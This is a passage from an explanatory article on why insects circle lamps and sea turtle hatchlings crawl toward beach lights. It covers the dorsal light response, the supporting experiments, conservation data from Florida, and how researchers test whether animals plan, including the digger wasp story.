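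An experiment with lit sheets tested this more directly. Insects flew beneath an overhead sheet with little disruption, but when the sheet was on the ground, they turned over and often crashed. The dorsal light response turns an insect's back toward light, so light from overhead keeps it upright. If insects were trying to reach the brightest place in view, the overhead sheet should have drawn them upward.

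In another experiment, the team switched the light from one lamp to another while insects were circling, and 25 of 37 insects reversed the direction of their orbit. If an insect is circling with the lamp on its left and the light switches to its right, an insect that tilts its back toward light will roll right and start circling the other way. An insect that uses the light as a compass will turn around until the new lamp is on its left, then circle in the same direction as before. Most insects behaved in the first way, but 12 did not, so the result is less clear-cut than the posture measurements. If each insect had been equally likely to reverse or not, 25 or more would have reversed about 2% of the time.

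### How a tilt becomes an orbit

The team also wrote down a rule for steering and simulated insects that followed it. In simplified form, the rule is

steering = k₁θ + k₂γ + k₃β.

Each angle is an error, and each k is a *gain*, which sets how strongly the insect corrects that error.

The first term is the dorsal light response. The angle θ is how far the insect's back points away from the light. If the lamp is directly to the left of an upright insect, θ is 90°, and the term rolls the insect to the left. If k₁ is zero, the insect ignores the lamp.

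The second term pulls the insect back toward true vertical. The angle γ is how far its back tilts from straight up. An insect might sense this tilt through gravity, passive stability or other things it can see. Without this term, an insect beside a lamp would keep rolling until its back faced the lamp directly, and it would then have no upward lift.

The third term corrects the angle β between where the insect's body is pointing and where it is going. This keeps the insect from sliding sideways through the air, much as feathers keep an arrow pointing forward.

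An insect that follows this rule is a controller, like the imaginary animal that walked toward glare. The rule includes no goal of reaching the lamp, and it involves the sky only indirectly, because the light was usually above.

A simple case shows how the first two terms compete. Suppose a lamp is level with the insect and directly to its side, and ignore the third term. Let φ be the insect's *bank*, the angle by which it has rolled toward the lamp. The lamp term then has a remaining error of 90° − φ, and the vertical term has an error of φ in the opposite direction. The insect stops rolling when the two corrections are equal:

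k₁(90° − φ) = k₂φ.

If the two gains are equal, φ is 45°, and the insect settles halfway between the orientation it would take in response to the lamp alone and the one it would take in response to gravity alone.

An insect banked at 45° can't fly straight. Its wings push it along the direction its back is facing, so part of the lift, L, now acts sideways. To stay at the same height, an insect of mass m needs L cos φ = mg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The sideways part pulls it around a circle of radius r, so L sin φ = mv²/r. Dividing the second equation by the first gives

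r = v²/(g tan φ).

At 2 meters per second and a bank of 45°, the radius is 4/9.81, or about 0.4 meters. The table gives two other cases at the same speed. The gains and the speed are illustrative values, not measurements from a particular insect.

| Lamp gain compared with vertical gain | Bank | Radius of turn | Lift needed to stay level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 18° | 1.25 m | 1.05 times its weight |
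| Equal | 45° | 0.41 m | 1.41 times its weight |
| Four times | 72° | 0.13 m | 3.24 times its weight |

A strong response to the lamp is hard to sustain. An insect banked at 72° needs more than three times its normal lift to avoid losing height as it turns. A weak response produces a wide curve that might not look like circling.

The 0.4-meter circle is centered on the lamp only if the lamp is 0.4 meters away. If the lamp is instead 5 meters away on the left, the insect rolls and turns left until the lamp is straight ahead, where it no longer tilts the insect to either side. The insect then flies toward the lamp, although its rule includes nothing about approaching. This is only a rough guide to a real insect, because it leaves out the forward tilt that a lamp straight ahead would also cause. But it suggests that a direct approach is weak evidence of attraction, because a reflex for staying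 upright could sometimes produce one.

In simulations by Fabian and his colleagues, tilting toward the light was enough to produce erratic paths like those of real insects around lamps. This does not establish that real insects follow the same rule. The motion capture is stronger evidence because it showed the insects themselves tilting. The team calls its account the most plausible model for why insects gather at lamps, which leaves room for other causes.

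Popular accounts often describe the mistake in mental terms. The New York Times wrote that insects "believe" they have found the direction of the sky, and Fabian told Cosmos that they tend to "assume" light comes from above. In KSL's *Are insects drawn to light?*, Tyson Hedrick, a biologist who was not involved in the research, described it as a navigational problem for animals accustomed to using light to tell which way is up. These descriptions are reasonable shorthand, but an insect can follow the rule without believing anything about the sky.

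This changes how the lamp fits the definition of an evolutionary trap. An insect beside a lamp may not prefer one place to another, so a study comparing its preference for lit and unlit places would not reveal what it is responding to. The insect responds more strongly to the lamp's direction than is good for it, because light used to come from above. The harmful choice, if it can be called a choice, is how the insect holds its body.

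### Insects that do not tilt, and the moon

Two species in the team's experiments, the oleander hawkmoth and the vinegar fly, flew near the lights without the usual tilt. The hawkmoth is a large, strong flier and the vinegar fly, common in genetics laboratories, is tiny, so size alone can't explain why they didn't tilt.

Vinegar flies might rely on other senses. "Flight in the dark" describes experiments from 1952 in which the researcher turned off the lights and listened for insects hitting the ground. Bees, wasps and their relatives stopped flying and crashed at once, as did true bugs, but flies and mosquitoes kept flying. Flies have small vibrating organs behind their wings that sense rotation, which may help them do this. But hoverflies have these organs too and still need light from above to right themselves quickly, so the organs can't be the whole explanation.

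Hawkmoths may use the upper part of their view differently. *Integration of parallel pathways for flight control in a hawkmoth* reports that hummingbird hawkmoths slow down and line themselves up with patterns above them. This response is separate from the one that steers them by the movement of the scene below and beside them. The oleander hawkmoth is a different species, and this work did not test it at a lamp, but it shows that "light above means up" is too simple a description of how a moth uses the top of its field of view.

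No one yet knows why insects don't tilt toward a low moon, which is much brighter than the rest of the night sky. By the reasoning for the distant lamp, an insect with a strong response to the moon would turn toward it and keep flying that way. Selection would presumably have worked against this long before there were lamps.

The apparent size of the light might be part of the answer. The moon covers about half a degree of the sky. A lamp ten centimeters across covers nearly six degrees from a meter away and matches the moon's apparent size at about eleven and a half meters. If the reflex responds to light averaged over a large region, a nearby lamp could dominate it while the moon barely affected it. Brightness could matter too, since an insect close to a street lamp receives far more light from it than from the moon. An experimenter could separate the two effects by varying a light's apparent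 size, keeping the amount of light that reaches the insect constant, and recording how far the insect tilts. Until someone does this, the rule doesn't explain what sets k₁, which is a serious gap because k₁ determines whether the insect orbits.

### Moths farther from the lamp

The cameras could record only insects close to a lamp. To find out how many insects reach a lamp, researchers have to follow ones that start farther away. Degen, Storms and colleagues (2024), in *Shedding light with harmonic radar*, tracked moths released in the middle of a ring of six street lamps, each 85 meters away.

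Jacqueline Degen's *Data from: Shedding light with harmonic radar* (2024) records the flights of 95 male moths, released one at a time near Marburg, Germany, on warm summer nights in 2018. Researchers tracked some of them up to a kilometer from where they started. Each moth carried an antenna 12 millimeters long that weighed 10.5 milligrams and returned the radar's signal. Earlier control experiments had indicated that the antenna did not change how the moths flew.

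The team expected most moths to fly to a lamp, but only about 4% did. According to the dataset's description, the lamps were off for about half the moths. The 4% could therefore mean about four of all 95 moths, or about two of those released with the lamps on. The exact percentage is uncertain, but it is far below half in either case.

A rough calculation makes it less likely that distance from the lamps alone explains the 4%. It uses an attraction radius of 23 meters, which Tobias Degen's *Data from: Street lighting* (2016) gives from an earlier study of moths at street lights. It assumes that this radius applied in the later experiment, that the six lamps were evenly spaced, and that each moth flew straight out in a random direction. A moth would then pass within 23 meters of a lamp if its course were within about 16° of the lamp's direction. The six lamps would cover 188° of the 360° around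 the release point, so just over half the moths would come within range, and most of those would have flown past the lamp. The calculation is only rough because the two studies may have differed in their moths and lamps, and real moths don't fly straight.

The lamps still affected moths that didn't fly to them. Hawkmoths and the stout, furry lappet moths both took more winding paths when the lamps were on. The lamps also acted as a barrier to lappet moths, but only when the moon was not available as a cue. Degen and colleagues conclude that street lamps can divide up a landscape even for moths that never reach one.

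A dorsal light response could account for some of the winding, because a small tilt toward a distant lamp would bend a moth's path. But radar can't show which way a moth's back is facing, and the effect of the moon suggests that navigation also matters. Sondhi told Scientific American that navigating by the sky has nothing to do with why insects gather at lamps. That may be right for insects within a few meters of a lamp. Farther away, moths may need the moon to hold their course past the lamps. The lamps would then be interfering with navigation, but moths would not be using them as a compass in place of the moon. Degen said in 2024 that her team did not yet understand the interaction with the moon precisely.

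### New tests in 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments have mostly measured whether insects approach a light, how much their paths wind, or whether they move at all. They give only indirect evidence about the dorsal light response, but they make it less likely that one mechanism explains everything insects do at lamps.

The results that best support direct attraction come from *Lymantria xylina*, a moth related to the spongy moth. *Phototaxis Characteristics of Lymantria xylina* (2025) reports that in indoor tests, 45 of 133 males flew directly toward a lamp and another 30 flew, crawled or flapped their wings close to it. Cosmos had reported that insects in general don't fly directly at lights. The two observations may be compatible, because the moth experiment did not record body tilt, and a tilted insect can turn toward a distant lamp.

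The females' behavior is harder to explain by a reflex for staying upright. Of 121 females that were not laying eggs, only one flew directly toward the lamp, and none of 30 egg-laying females responded. Flying females need to know which way is up just as males do. If the females mostly stayed on the ground, we could learn little about flight from the difference. But if they flew as readily as the males, something besides the dorsal light response must have drawn the males to the lamp.

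In a much larger experiment, described in the 2026 preprint *Effects of artificial light colour, intensity, structure and contrast on moth flight*, researchers exposed more than 1,200 wild moths of 62 species to different LED lights and tracked over 500 flight paths in three dimensions. Whatever the color, brighter light made moths more likely to fly to it and made their paths more winding. White light affected their paths at lower levels than amber did, so a white lamp might disturb moths from farther away.

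Two of the preprint's other results fit the steering rule fairly well. Moths took more winding paths near one light than near three that together gave the same illumination. A single light gives the insect one strong direction to tilt toward, whereas the pulls of several separate lights would partly cancel out. Raising the background light also reduced both the winding and the flights to the lamp. If the extra light came from all around or above, the lamp would stand out less, which would have much the same effect as lowering k₁. But more background light might also help a dazzled insect, because its eyes would be less adapted to the dark. Moths were also less likely to take off when the background was brighter.

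Some separate evidence supports dazzling. Fabusova, Gaston and Troscianko (2024), in *Pulsed artificial light at night alters moth flight behaviour*, exposed 428 moths of 64 species to pulses of light like those from passing cars. A moth's eyes are slow to adjust to sudden brightness. Pulses from one kind of cool white LED led to more erratic flight and more flights toward the light. A pulse could cause both dazzling and tilting, so this result doesn't separate them, but it is a reason not to rule out dazzling just because insects orbit a steady lamp smoothly.

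Lamps can also keep insects in place after they stop flying. Briolat, Galloway and colleagues (2026), in *Severe and widespread reductions in night-time activity of nocturnal moths*, filmed 843 moths of 23 species in small outdoor chambers throughout the night. White LEDs at 10 lux, about the level directly beneath a typical street lamp, reduced the moths' activity by an average of 85% compared with natural darkness. Amber light of the same intensity had a similar effect. Disorientation in flight is unlikely to have caused the drop, because the LEDs lit the chambers from above and the dorsal light response would therefore keep a moth upright. A moth that crashes or lands beside a lamp may stay there because the light suppresses its activity. Moths could then accumulate at lamps even if each one arrived by accident. *Dose–effects in behavioural responses of moths to light* mentions insects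 resting on the ground and on walls beneath lights, which a rule for steering in flight could not explain alone.

On a larger scale, some moths head away from light. *Skyglow-Induced Luminance Gradients Influence Orientation in a Migratory Moth* (2025) reports that 25 migrating moths tested on moonless nights tended to head northeast, toward the darker part of the sky and away from the main sources of light pollution. Their normal autumn migration would have taken them south. Indoors, moths from a generation that does not migrate also turned toward the darker side, and they changed direction when the researchers switched the sides. If moths were generally drawn to light, they would have turned toward the brighter side. These moths may be using the brightness of the horizon to choose a heading, while a moth beside a lamp is using brightness to stay upright.

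How researchers collect moths may also affect their results. In the 2026 preprint, moths from light traps were less likely to fly than moths caught with nets, but those that did fly were more likely to go toward the light. Light traps may catch the moths most inclined to fly to lamps, or the trap may change how they behave afterward. Either way, experiments on light-trapped moths could overstate how often an ordinary moth flies to a lamp. Field films have a related limitation, because they show what insects do at the lamp but leave out those that flew past.

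The University of Oldenburg's *How light pollution disrupts orientation in moths* describes a current project by Jacqueline Degen, who is studying how moonlight, street lighting, weather and cloud together affect privet hawkmoths and elephant hawkmoths. Both species navigate by the moon and stars. If her team finds that lamps bend the moths' paths even when the moon is up, the next step would be to record the moths' posture tens of meters from a lamp. Radar can track moths at that distance, but no one has yet seen whether they tilt there.

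## Turtle hatchlings and beach lighting

A turtle hatchling on a lit beach usually turns toward the lamp and keeps crawling toward it, sometimes onto a road. This differs from a moth, which can end up at a lamp without heading for it.

### Finding the sea in the dark

Sea turtles bury their eggs above the high-tide line and leave. According to Witherington, Martin and Trindell (2014) in *Understanding, Assessing, and Resolving Light-Pollution Problems on Sea Turtle Nesting Beaches*, a technical report for Florida's wildlife agency, the young stay under the sand for one to seven days after hatching. They then come up together, usually at night, once the sand near the surface has stopped warming, and crawl to the water almost without pausing. Those that don't reach it quickly often die from exhaustion, dehydration or predation.

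Hatchlings find the water almost entirely by sight. With both eyes covered, they circle or stay where they are, and when they can see, the slope of the beach has little influence on them. In the 1960s, Nicholas Mrosovsky and Sara Shettleworth covered parts of hatchlings' eyes, and the hatchlings made odd turning movements. This would make sense if a hatchling turns until both eyes receive equal light, because covering one side creates a difference that turning can't remove. Alternatively, sensors across both eyes might detect the brightest direction all at once. Either mechanism would make the hatchling a controller, and Witherington and colleagues think the evidence can't distinguish between them.

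In experiments with controlled lighting, hatchlings of three species headed in the direction that would appear brightest to a detector with a field of view about 180° wide. The field is only a few degrees high for green turtles and olive ridleys. For loggerheads, the species that nests most in Florida, it extends from about 10° below the horizon to 30° above it. The field's width keeps a small bright patch on the horizon from drawing a hatchling along a slanting path to the water, and its limited height excludes most overhead light.

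Hatchlings' attraction to light also depends on its color. In the early 1990s, Blair Witherington and Karen Bjorndal gave hatchlings a choice between a dark window and one lit by a single wavelength. Green turtles, hawksbills and olive ridleys went readily to anything from near-ultraviolet to yellow but showed little interest in orange or red. Loggerheads preferred light from near-ultraviolet through green and avoided brighter yellow lights, although a later study of Australian loggerheads found no such aversion. Part of the preference for blue over red comes from the eye, since red light has to be about 100 times as intense as blue to produce the same response in a green turtle's retina. But Mrosovsky found that red had to be about 600 times as intense before hatchlings were equally attracted to the two, so they seem to prefer blue more strongly than their eyes' sensitivity explains.

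Hatchlings also crawl away from tall dark shapes, which on most beaches are the dune and its plants. It is hard to tell whether they respond to the shape itself or to the darkness it causes. Witherington tried to separate the two by placing loggerhead hatchlings between a surface with black and white stripes and an evenly lit one. When the striped side was twice as bright as the even side, the hatchlings still crawled away from the stripes. When it was three times as bright, they had no common direction, and when it was five times as bright, most of them crawled toward it. Hatchlings therefore do respond to shape, but enough light can overcome that response.

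Polarization, which matters greatly to mayflies, seems to matter little here. Loggerheads showed no preference between polarized and unpolarized lights.

### Why it worked, and what a lamp changes

On a dark beach, light from the sky reaches a hatchling from over the open sea, while the dune blocks it on the landward side. Witherington (2022) says in *Why Are Lights on the Beach Bad for Sea Turtles?* that heading for a broad, low, bright horizon has consistently led hatchlings to the sea for millennia.

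Measurements on nesting beaches show that the brightest direction is seaward on clear, moonless nights, but toward the moon when the moon is near the horizon. Witherington tested loggerheads on an east-facing beach at moonset, when the moon was low on the landward side. Hatchlings in clear cylinders crawled toward the sea, while those in cylinders covered in wax paper, which let light through but blurred all shapes, crawled roughly toward the moon. In an earlier test, Mrosovsky and a colleague had put wax-paper goggles on loggerheads, which still went seaward. Hatchlings apparently don't need to see shapes on an ordinary night, but they can use them to find the sea when another direction is brighter.

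The moon lights the sky, water and sand around a hatchling, so a moonlit scene has some brightness in every direction. A lamp is much closer, so it can look very bright to the hatchling while lighting little else, which makes one direction overwhelmingly brighter than the others.

The stripe experiment gives a rough idea of the consequences. Suppose the seaward side of a dark beach has a brightness of 3 and the landward side a brightness of 1. A distant lamp behind the dune adds 8 to the landward side, a nearer lamp adds 14, and a full moon adds 12 to both sides. (These numbers are invented.) If hatchlings respond to a dune as they did to the stripes, they should behave as follows:

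| Night | Seaward | Landward | Landward ÷ seaward | Expected crawl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lamp or moon | 3 | 1 | 0.3 | To the sea |
| Distant lamp | 3 | 9 | 3 | No common direction |
| Nearer lamp | 3 | 15 | 5 | Toward the lamp |
| Nearer lamp and full moon | 15 | 27 | 1.8 | To the sea |

Dune height should also matter, because a taller dune is a stronger cue. Tuxbury and Salmon tested this in *Competitive interactions between artificial lighting and natural cues during seafinding* (2005), using a laboratory arena with a light on the "land" side and a dark silhouette behind it. The light disrupted seaward crawling when the silhouette was low but not when it was high.

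Witherington and colleagues call a nearby lamp a supernormal stimulus. The better evidence for this is that many hatchlings on a lit beach crawl toward the lamp even though the natural horizon is also in view. The vigor of the crawl doesn't support it, since Witherington and colleagues also report that artificial lighting mostly changes where hatchlings crawl, not how hard. Wooley, Keiner and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Artificial Light on Orientation of Hatchling Loggerhead Sea Turtles*, used an infrared camera to film hatchlings leaving 21 nests in South Carolina and found that they crawled faster in moonlight and more slowly under light pollution. Hatchlings that prefer the lamp often die as a result, so beach lighting is a good example of a severe trap.

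### Crawling the wrong way and crawling in circles

Biologists distinguish two ways lighting leads hatchlings astray. In *misorientation*, a hatchling crawls steadily in the wrong direction. Whole groups may do this together, leaving fairly straight tracks along the beach toward a lamp. In *disorientation*, a hatchling crawls just as hard but keeps changing direction or circles. Only a misoriented hatchling looks like an animal competently pursuing the wrong target.

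Misoriented hatchlings often start to circle when they reach the lamp. This may be partly because they respond only to light within a limited vertical band. For a hatchling within about 17 meters of a ten-meter lamppost, the lamp is more than 30° above the horizon, which is outside the loggerhead's band. The hatchling could then steer only by the light falling on the ground and nearby objects. This explanation is rough, since the limit is probably not sharp. In one experiment, green turtles headed for a lamp more than 10° above them, although their band supposedly covers only a few degrees.

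Shadows on the beach can also make hatchlings circle. A hatchling in the shadow of a building crawls toward the brighter sand outside it. There it sees the lamp and turns toward it, which takes it back into the shadow. It may repeat this until it is exhausted, leaving circling tracks in the middle of the beach with no lamp overhead.

*Filtered Streetlights Attract Hatchling Marine Turtles* (2006) suggests that disorientation probably occurs when a lamp and the natural cues both influence a hatchling's direction but neither is strong enough to determine it. The stripe experiment is consistent with this, because the hatchlings lost their common direction at an intermediate brightness. But a group can lack a common direction even if every hatchling crawls straight, so that result alone doesn't show that the individuals were disoriented.

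### Hatchlings and the moon

The evidence is mostly against the idea that hatchlings mistake lamps for the moon. They emerge in every phase of the moon, depending on when their mother laid the eggs and how long these took to develop, and they find the sea on moonless nights. Popular accounts often describe them navigating by moonlight, as FOX 13's *How amber lights are saving baby sea turtles in Tampa Bay* does. Witherington and colleagues suspect that people associate hatchlings with the full moon because that is when hatchlings are easiest to see.

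Records suggest that moonlight helps keep hatchlings from going astray. McNally, Oakley and colleagues (2026), in *Disorientation patterns of loggerhead sea turtle (Caretta caretta) hatchlings in Pinellas County*, found that the moon was on average 40% illuminated on nights when hatchlings went astray and 60% on nights when they didn't. Pinellas County's beaches face west, so a full moon is on the landward side for the first half of the night and should lead hatchlings inland if they normally follow it. The averages don't show whether the moon was up when the hatchlings emerged, but they agree with older records. Most of 201 disorientation cases reported in Florida in 1992 occurred around the new moon.

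The likely reason, given in the last row of the table, is that moonlight brightens every direction, so the lamp stands out less and hatchlings can rely on the shape of the dune. The moon can mislead hatchlings, but in the tests with wax-paper cylinders this happened only when the moon was low and the hatchlings couldn't see shapes. A simpler explanation of the lamp's effect is that it makes the wrong side of the beach too bright.

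### From the beach to open water

Light is the first of several cues that guide a hatchling out to sea. Once it is swimming, it relies less on light and more on waves. Waves near a beach generally roll toward shore, so a hatchling that swims into them heads offshore. Farther out, it can hold its course by the earth's magnetic field. Each stage needs only a simple response to a cue, and together these responses can take a hatchling from its nest to the open ocean without a map of the route.

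A hatchling's error on land can persist in the water. Witherington and colleagues report that when the sea is flat, hatchlings set their swimming direction by the direction in which they crawled. A hatchling that has wandered under lamps may then have no good heading to continue. If there are waves, they give it a new cue to the direction of open water.

Lost time also harms hatchlings. A hatchling lives on its remaining yolk, so the energy it uses crawling around a parking lot is not available for the swim. Harewood and Horrocks (2007) cite evidence that loggerheads are worse at heading seaward after a long period of misorientation, and that hatchlings that reach the sea after such a period are in a compromised state.

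Lamps can also affect hatchlings that are already swimming. People have seen some leave the surf and return to land near lights, and thousands of green turtle hatchlings swam in circles beside a brightly lit boat off Raine Island, Australia. *Artificial light on water attracts turtle hatchlings during their near shore transit* describes a controlled test in which researchers attached acoustic transmitters to 40 green turtle hatchlings and followed them through an array of 36 underwater receivers, with an artificial light on for 20 of them. With the light on, 88% of the tracks pointed toward it, and the hatchlings took an average of 19.5 minutes to leave the array, compared with 15.8 minutes with it off. Fast offshore currents changed the direction of the tracks when the light was off but had little or no effect when it was on, which suggests that the hatchlings were steering toward the light.

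In a study off Florida, predators took about 5% of loggerhead hatchlings in their first 15 minutes of swimming. At that rate, a 3.7-minute delay would let predators take roughly one more hatchling in 80. The loss could be higher, because lights also attract the fish that eat hatchlings. The delay also complicates the idea that hatchlings switch to using waves for guidance in the surf, since light evidently still influences them after they enter the water.

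### How many hatchlings go astray

The Florida Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission's *Artificial Lighting and Sea Turtle Hatchling Behavior* says that disorientation from lighting kills thousands of hatchlings in the state each year. *Shining a Light on Conservation (Not the Beach)* (2026), by the National Wildlife Federation, a campaign group, estimates that lighting disorients 100,000 a year in Florida. Both figures are approximate, and the second is not an official count. They could both be right, because some disoriented hatchlings survive.

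Official monitoring counts nests. Surveyors walk or drive the beach in the morning to check the previous night's tracks. In Pinellas County, they recorded a disorientation event when tracks showed that at least five hatchlings from one nest had gone astray. Despite the name, these events include misorientation, so the totals don't distinguish hatchlings that crawl steadily toward a lamp from those that circle.

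McNally and colleagues cite a statewide average of 3% of nests for 2018, but local rates can be far higher, as the table shows. The figures for Sanibel and Captiva, two islands in southwest Florida, are from SCCF's *After 9, It's Turtle Time* (2025), and those for Anna Maria Island are from the Anna Maria Island Sun's *Turtle Watch reports fatal hatchling disorientations* (2026).

| Place and period | Nests with disorientation |
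|---|---|
| Florida, 2018 | 3% |
| Pinellas County, 2018–2023 | 36% (377 of 1,048) |
| Sanibel and Captiva, 2024 | 5.9% (50 of 843) |
| Sanibel and Captiva, 2025, to August 19 | 9.5% (84 of 884) |
| Anna Maria Island, 2025 | 31% |

These percentages are not strictly comparable, because the Pinellas rate is based only on nests from which hatchlings emerged, while the Sanibel and Captiva rates are based on every nest laid. The Pinellas rate would be about 25% if it were based on every nest laid, which is still high.

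Counts of affected nests also don't show how many hatchlings went astray. In Pinellas, an average of about half the hatchlings from an affected nest did so, but the share ranged from 4% to 100%. McNally and colleagues report that 39% of the disoriented hatchlings reached the water and that researchers generally presume the rest died. They think 39% is probably too low, because tides and beachgoers wipe out tracks. Another 6% reached roads or parking lots. In August 2026, volunteers on Anna Maria Island found 55 loggerhead hatchlings dead on a single road after one night.

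Many cases leave no obvious trace. At Melbourne Beach, a caretaker was surprised to learn that hundreds of dead hatchlings had piled up beneath a lamp on the property, apparently over many nights. Witherington and colleagues therefore regard disorientation reports as useful for finding harmful lamps but not for estimating how many hatchlings die. The effect on populations is even harder to measure. *Impacts of artificial light at night in marine ecosystems* notes that turtles take decades to mature, so a beach could lose hatchlings for many years before fewer adults returned to nest.

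### Amber lamps, shields and dunes

The wavelength experiments suggested an easy remedy. If loggerheads ignore or avoid yellow to red light, street lamps of those colors should be harmless to them. A Florida power company therefore put orange filters on hundreds of coastal street lamps.

*Filtered Streetlights Attract Hatchling Marine Turtles* tested whether filters stop streetlights from attracting hatchlings. The researchers released hatchlings in the middle of a dark arena with 60 pockets around its edge and recorded which pocket each one fell into. A small light imitated a high-pressure sodium street lamp as seen from a nest. It was off, on without a filter, behind an amber filter that blocked wavelengths below 530 nanometers, or behind a red filter that blocked those below 570. Thirty loggerheads and thirty green turtles went through each condition. In darkness, neither species headed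 in a common direction, but the light strongly attracted both species with either filter or none.

The researchers then put loggerheads in a T-shaped maze, 25 for each test, with a light at one end of the crossbar. When the light was as bright as a street lamp 60 meters away, 96% turned toward the unfiltered lamp, 84% toward the red one and 76% toward the amber one. Oddly, when it was as bright as a lamp 40 meters away, only the unfiltered lamp attracted them significantly. This fits the earlier finding that loggerheads avoid yellow light only when it is fairly bright. A filter could therefore work near a lamp and fail farther away.

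With the unfiltered lamp at one end and a filtered one at the other, most loggerheads chose the unfiltered lamp. The choices evened out only when the researchers dimmed it to a hundredth of its brightness. This suggests that a filter reduces a lamp's attraction roughly as much as dimming it a hundredfold, but the estimate is approximate because they changed the brightness in tenfold steps and tested few turtles at each. On a dark beach, a filtered lamp may still be the brightest thing in view. The researchers concluded that lowering, shielding or turning off lamps works better than filtering them.

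Amber LEDs, which have since replaced many filtered lamps, can also disrupt sea-finding, especially on moonless nights, according to research cited by McNally and colleagues. FOX 13 reports that the utility Duke Energy has replaced more than 2,500 coastal lamps in Florida with amber ones, 91% of them in Pinellas County. Amber lamps are probably better than white ones, but the number of lamps replaced doesn't show how many hatchlings this has saved. Estimating that would require comparing similar beaches with and without the new lamps, or the same beaches before and after the change.

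The recent evidence on shielding individual nests is also limited. In the Pinellas study, crews put barriers around 23 nests to block artificial light. Hatchlings went astray at five of these nests (about 22%), compared with 36% of the other nests. But the sample is small, and the crews didn't choose the nests at random. They may have put barriers where the lighting was worst, which would make the barriers look less effective than they are.

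Raising the dune is another option, since a high silhouette still guided hatchlings despite the light in Tuxbury and Salmon's arena. The Pinellas records offer some support. In an average year, hatchlings went astray from 29% of nests on the upper third of the beach, nearest the dunes or buildings, and from 49% of those on the middle third. However, the county has few natural dunes, and residents may object to new ones that block their view of the sea.

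## How far these animals are from planning, and how their errors are corrected

None of the explanations so far for hatchlings, moths, beetles and gulls involves planning. That alone doesn't show that the animals don't plan, because the two imaginary animals on the dry plain behaved alike until a road crossed it. Experimenters have several ways to tell whether a real animal searches or only reacts.

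### Tests for planning

The simplest test of planning is to remove the object of an action while the animal is still acting. An animal guided by what it expects to achieve should stop once it can tell the object is gone. If it carries on, the action probably runs to completion on its own once triggered.

The psychologist Anthony Dickinson and his colleagues developed a more demanding test with rats, called *outcome devaluation*. In a version that Christopher Adams and Dickinson published in 1981, rats learned to press a lever for food pellets. Away from the lever, the researchers then made the rats ill after they ate pellets, until the rats avoided them. When the rats got the lever back, it no longer delivered anything. These rats pressed it less than other rats that had learned to avoid a different food, which they had never had to press for.

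The lever had to be empty during the test because rats that still received pellets could have learned then that pressing now led to something nasty. Instead, they had to combine two things they had learned separately, that the lever produced pellets and that the pellets were bad. Adams later found that rats trained with 100 rewarded presses passed the test, but rats trained with 500 kept pressing as if the pellets were still good. The same action in the same species can therefore depend on its expected outcome at first and become a habit later, so a result applies only to the behavior tested and the amount of practice the animal has had.

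A third test blocks the direct route, so the animal must move away from its target to reach it. A controller would push against the barrier, while an animal that searches would go around it, as with the imaginary fence beside the road. But an animal can also get around a barrier by wandering, so a good detour test includes a promising-looking dead end and scores the animal's first choice.

Nobody seems to have tried outcome devaluation on moths at lamps, turtle hatchlings, beetles on bottles or gull chicks. It is hard to see how anyone could with hatchlings, because a hatchling crawls to the sea once, before it has any experience of it, and so has no learned value that an experimenter could lower. Gull chicks are better candidates because their pecking leads to food. A researcher could feed chicks fish after they peck at a red rod and insects after they peck at a blue one, make them sick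 after eating fish in a place without rods, and then show them both rods without giving any food. The chicks should peck less at the red rod if they expect fish from it, but not if they peck only because pecking at red was rewarded before.

### The goose and the missing egg

In the classic example of an action that continues after its object is gone, a greylag goose keeps drawing its beak back to the nest after someone has removed the egg. The side-to-side movements that keep the egg from slipping away stop, because they depend on the egg touching the beak. So the goose's nervous system registers the loss, but this doesn't stop the pull toward the nest.

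This is good evidence that the goose doesn't use the expected result to control the pull. It is much weaker evidence about the decision to retrieve the egg, which the goose made before anyone touched it. People, who can plan, also complete movements that no longer serve a purpose, such as stepping down hard on a stair that isn't there. To test the goose's decision, an experimenter would have to change what retrieving leads to, or put an obstacle between the goose and the egg, before the goose stretched out its neck.

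### The wasp that repeats itself

The digger wasp is a more famous but less reliable example of mindless behavior. A female paralyzes a cricket, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes inside briefly before pulling it in as food for her young. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in again, and according to the usual story she will repeat this forever.

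Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traces the story to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who reported in 1879 that he had moved one wasp's cricket forty times with the same result. On the same pages, Fabre reported that wasps in a second colony of the same species repeated the routine two or three times and then dragged the cricket straight in. In a third place, the wasps repeated it every time. Fabre called the quicker wasps a minority, without explaining how he knew. He rejected evolution and believed that instincts never varied, so the wasps that kept repeating the routine suited his view.

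The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham held the opposite view, and a wasp in their test pulled her grasshopper in after they had moved it away a handful of times. A popular book of 1931, *The Science of Life*, gave Fabre's forty repetitions and the Peckhams' contrary result in the same paragraph. The engineer Dean Wooldridge drew on that book for his 1963 book on the brain, but he kept only the forty repetitions and left out both the Peckhams and Fabre's name. Daniel Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter then quoted Wooldridge, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for mechanical behavior that looks clever. Keijzer points out that philosophers and cognitive scientists mostly took the story from Wooldridge's passage, which gave them little chance of checking it.

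Biologists went on repeating the test, with these results:

| Researchers | Wasps | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fabre, 1879 | *Sphex flavipennis*, several colonies | Forty repetitions by one wasp, but only two or three in one colony |
| The Peckhams, around 1900 | *Sphex ichneumonea*, one wasp | About four repetitions on two days and seven on another |
| Baerends, 1941 | *Ammophila adriaansei* | Up to 20 repetitions |
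| Teschner, 1959 | *Ammophila sabulosa* | No more than three or four repetitions |
| Brockmann, 1985 | *Sphex ichneumoneus*, 31 wasps | 12 repeated the visit all 15 times, 10 broke the pattern, and 9 gave up or did not finish |

Jane Brockmann's test was the most systematic. She moved each wasp's prey to 15 positions in random order, two to eight centimeters from the entrance. She then put it back where the wasp had left it, and the wasps always drew it in from there. Of the 22 wasps that either completed the series or broke the pattern, 55% completed it, so the tendency to repeat was strong but far from universal.

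Repeating the visit can also be sensible. Brockmann thinks the repeated visit is almost certainly an adaptation to prey that can jam in the burrow if the wasp pulls it in badly. Walter Teschner noticed that some wasps use the visit to turn around, so that they can come out head first and grab the prey. Suppose a visit takes one minute and a wasp loses three hours if a cricket jams (both figures are invented). Another visit is then worthwhile if such visits prevent a jam more than once in 180 times. In the experiment, someone moved the cricket every time, which the wasps' ancestors never had to cope with.

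The wasps that broke the pattern may not have been planning, either. If each visit slightly weakens the tendency to make another, the wasp will eventually skip the visit and pull the cricket in without predicting anything. The Peckhams' wasp fits this explanation fairly well, because she took longer to break the pattern on the last day than on the earlier ones, which would be surprising if she had worked out that the visit was pointless.

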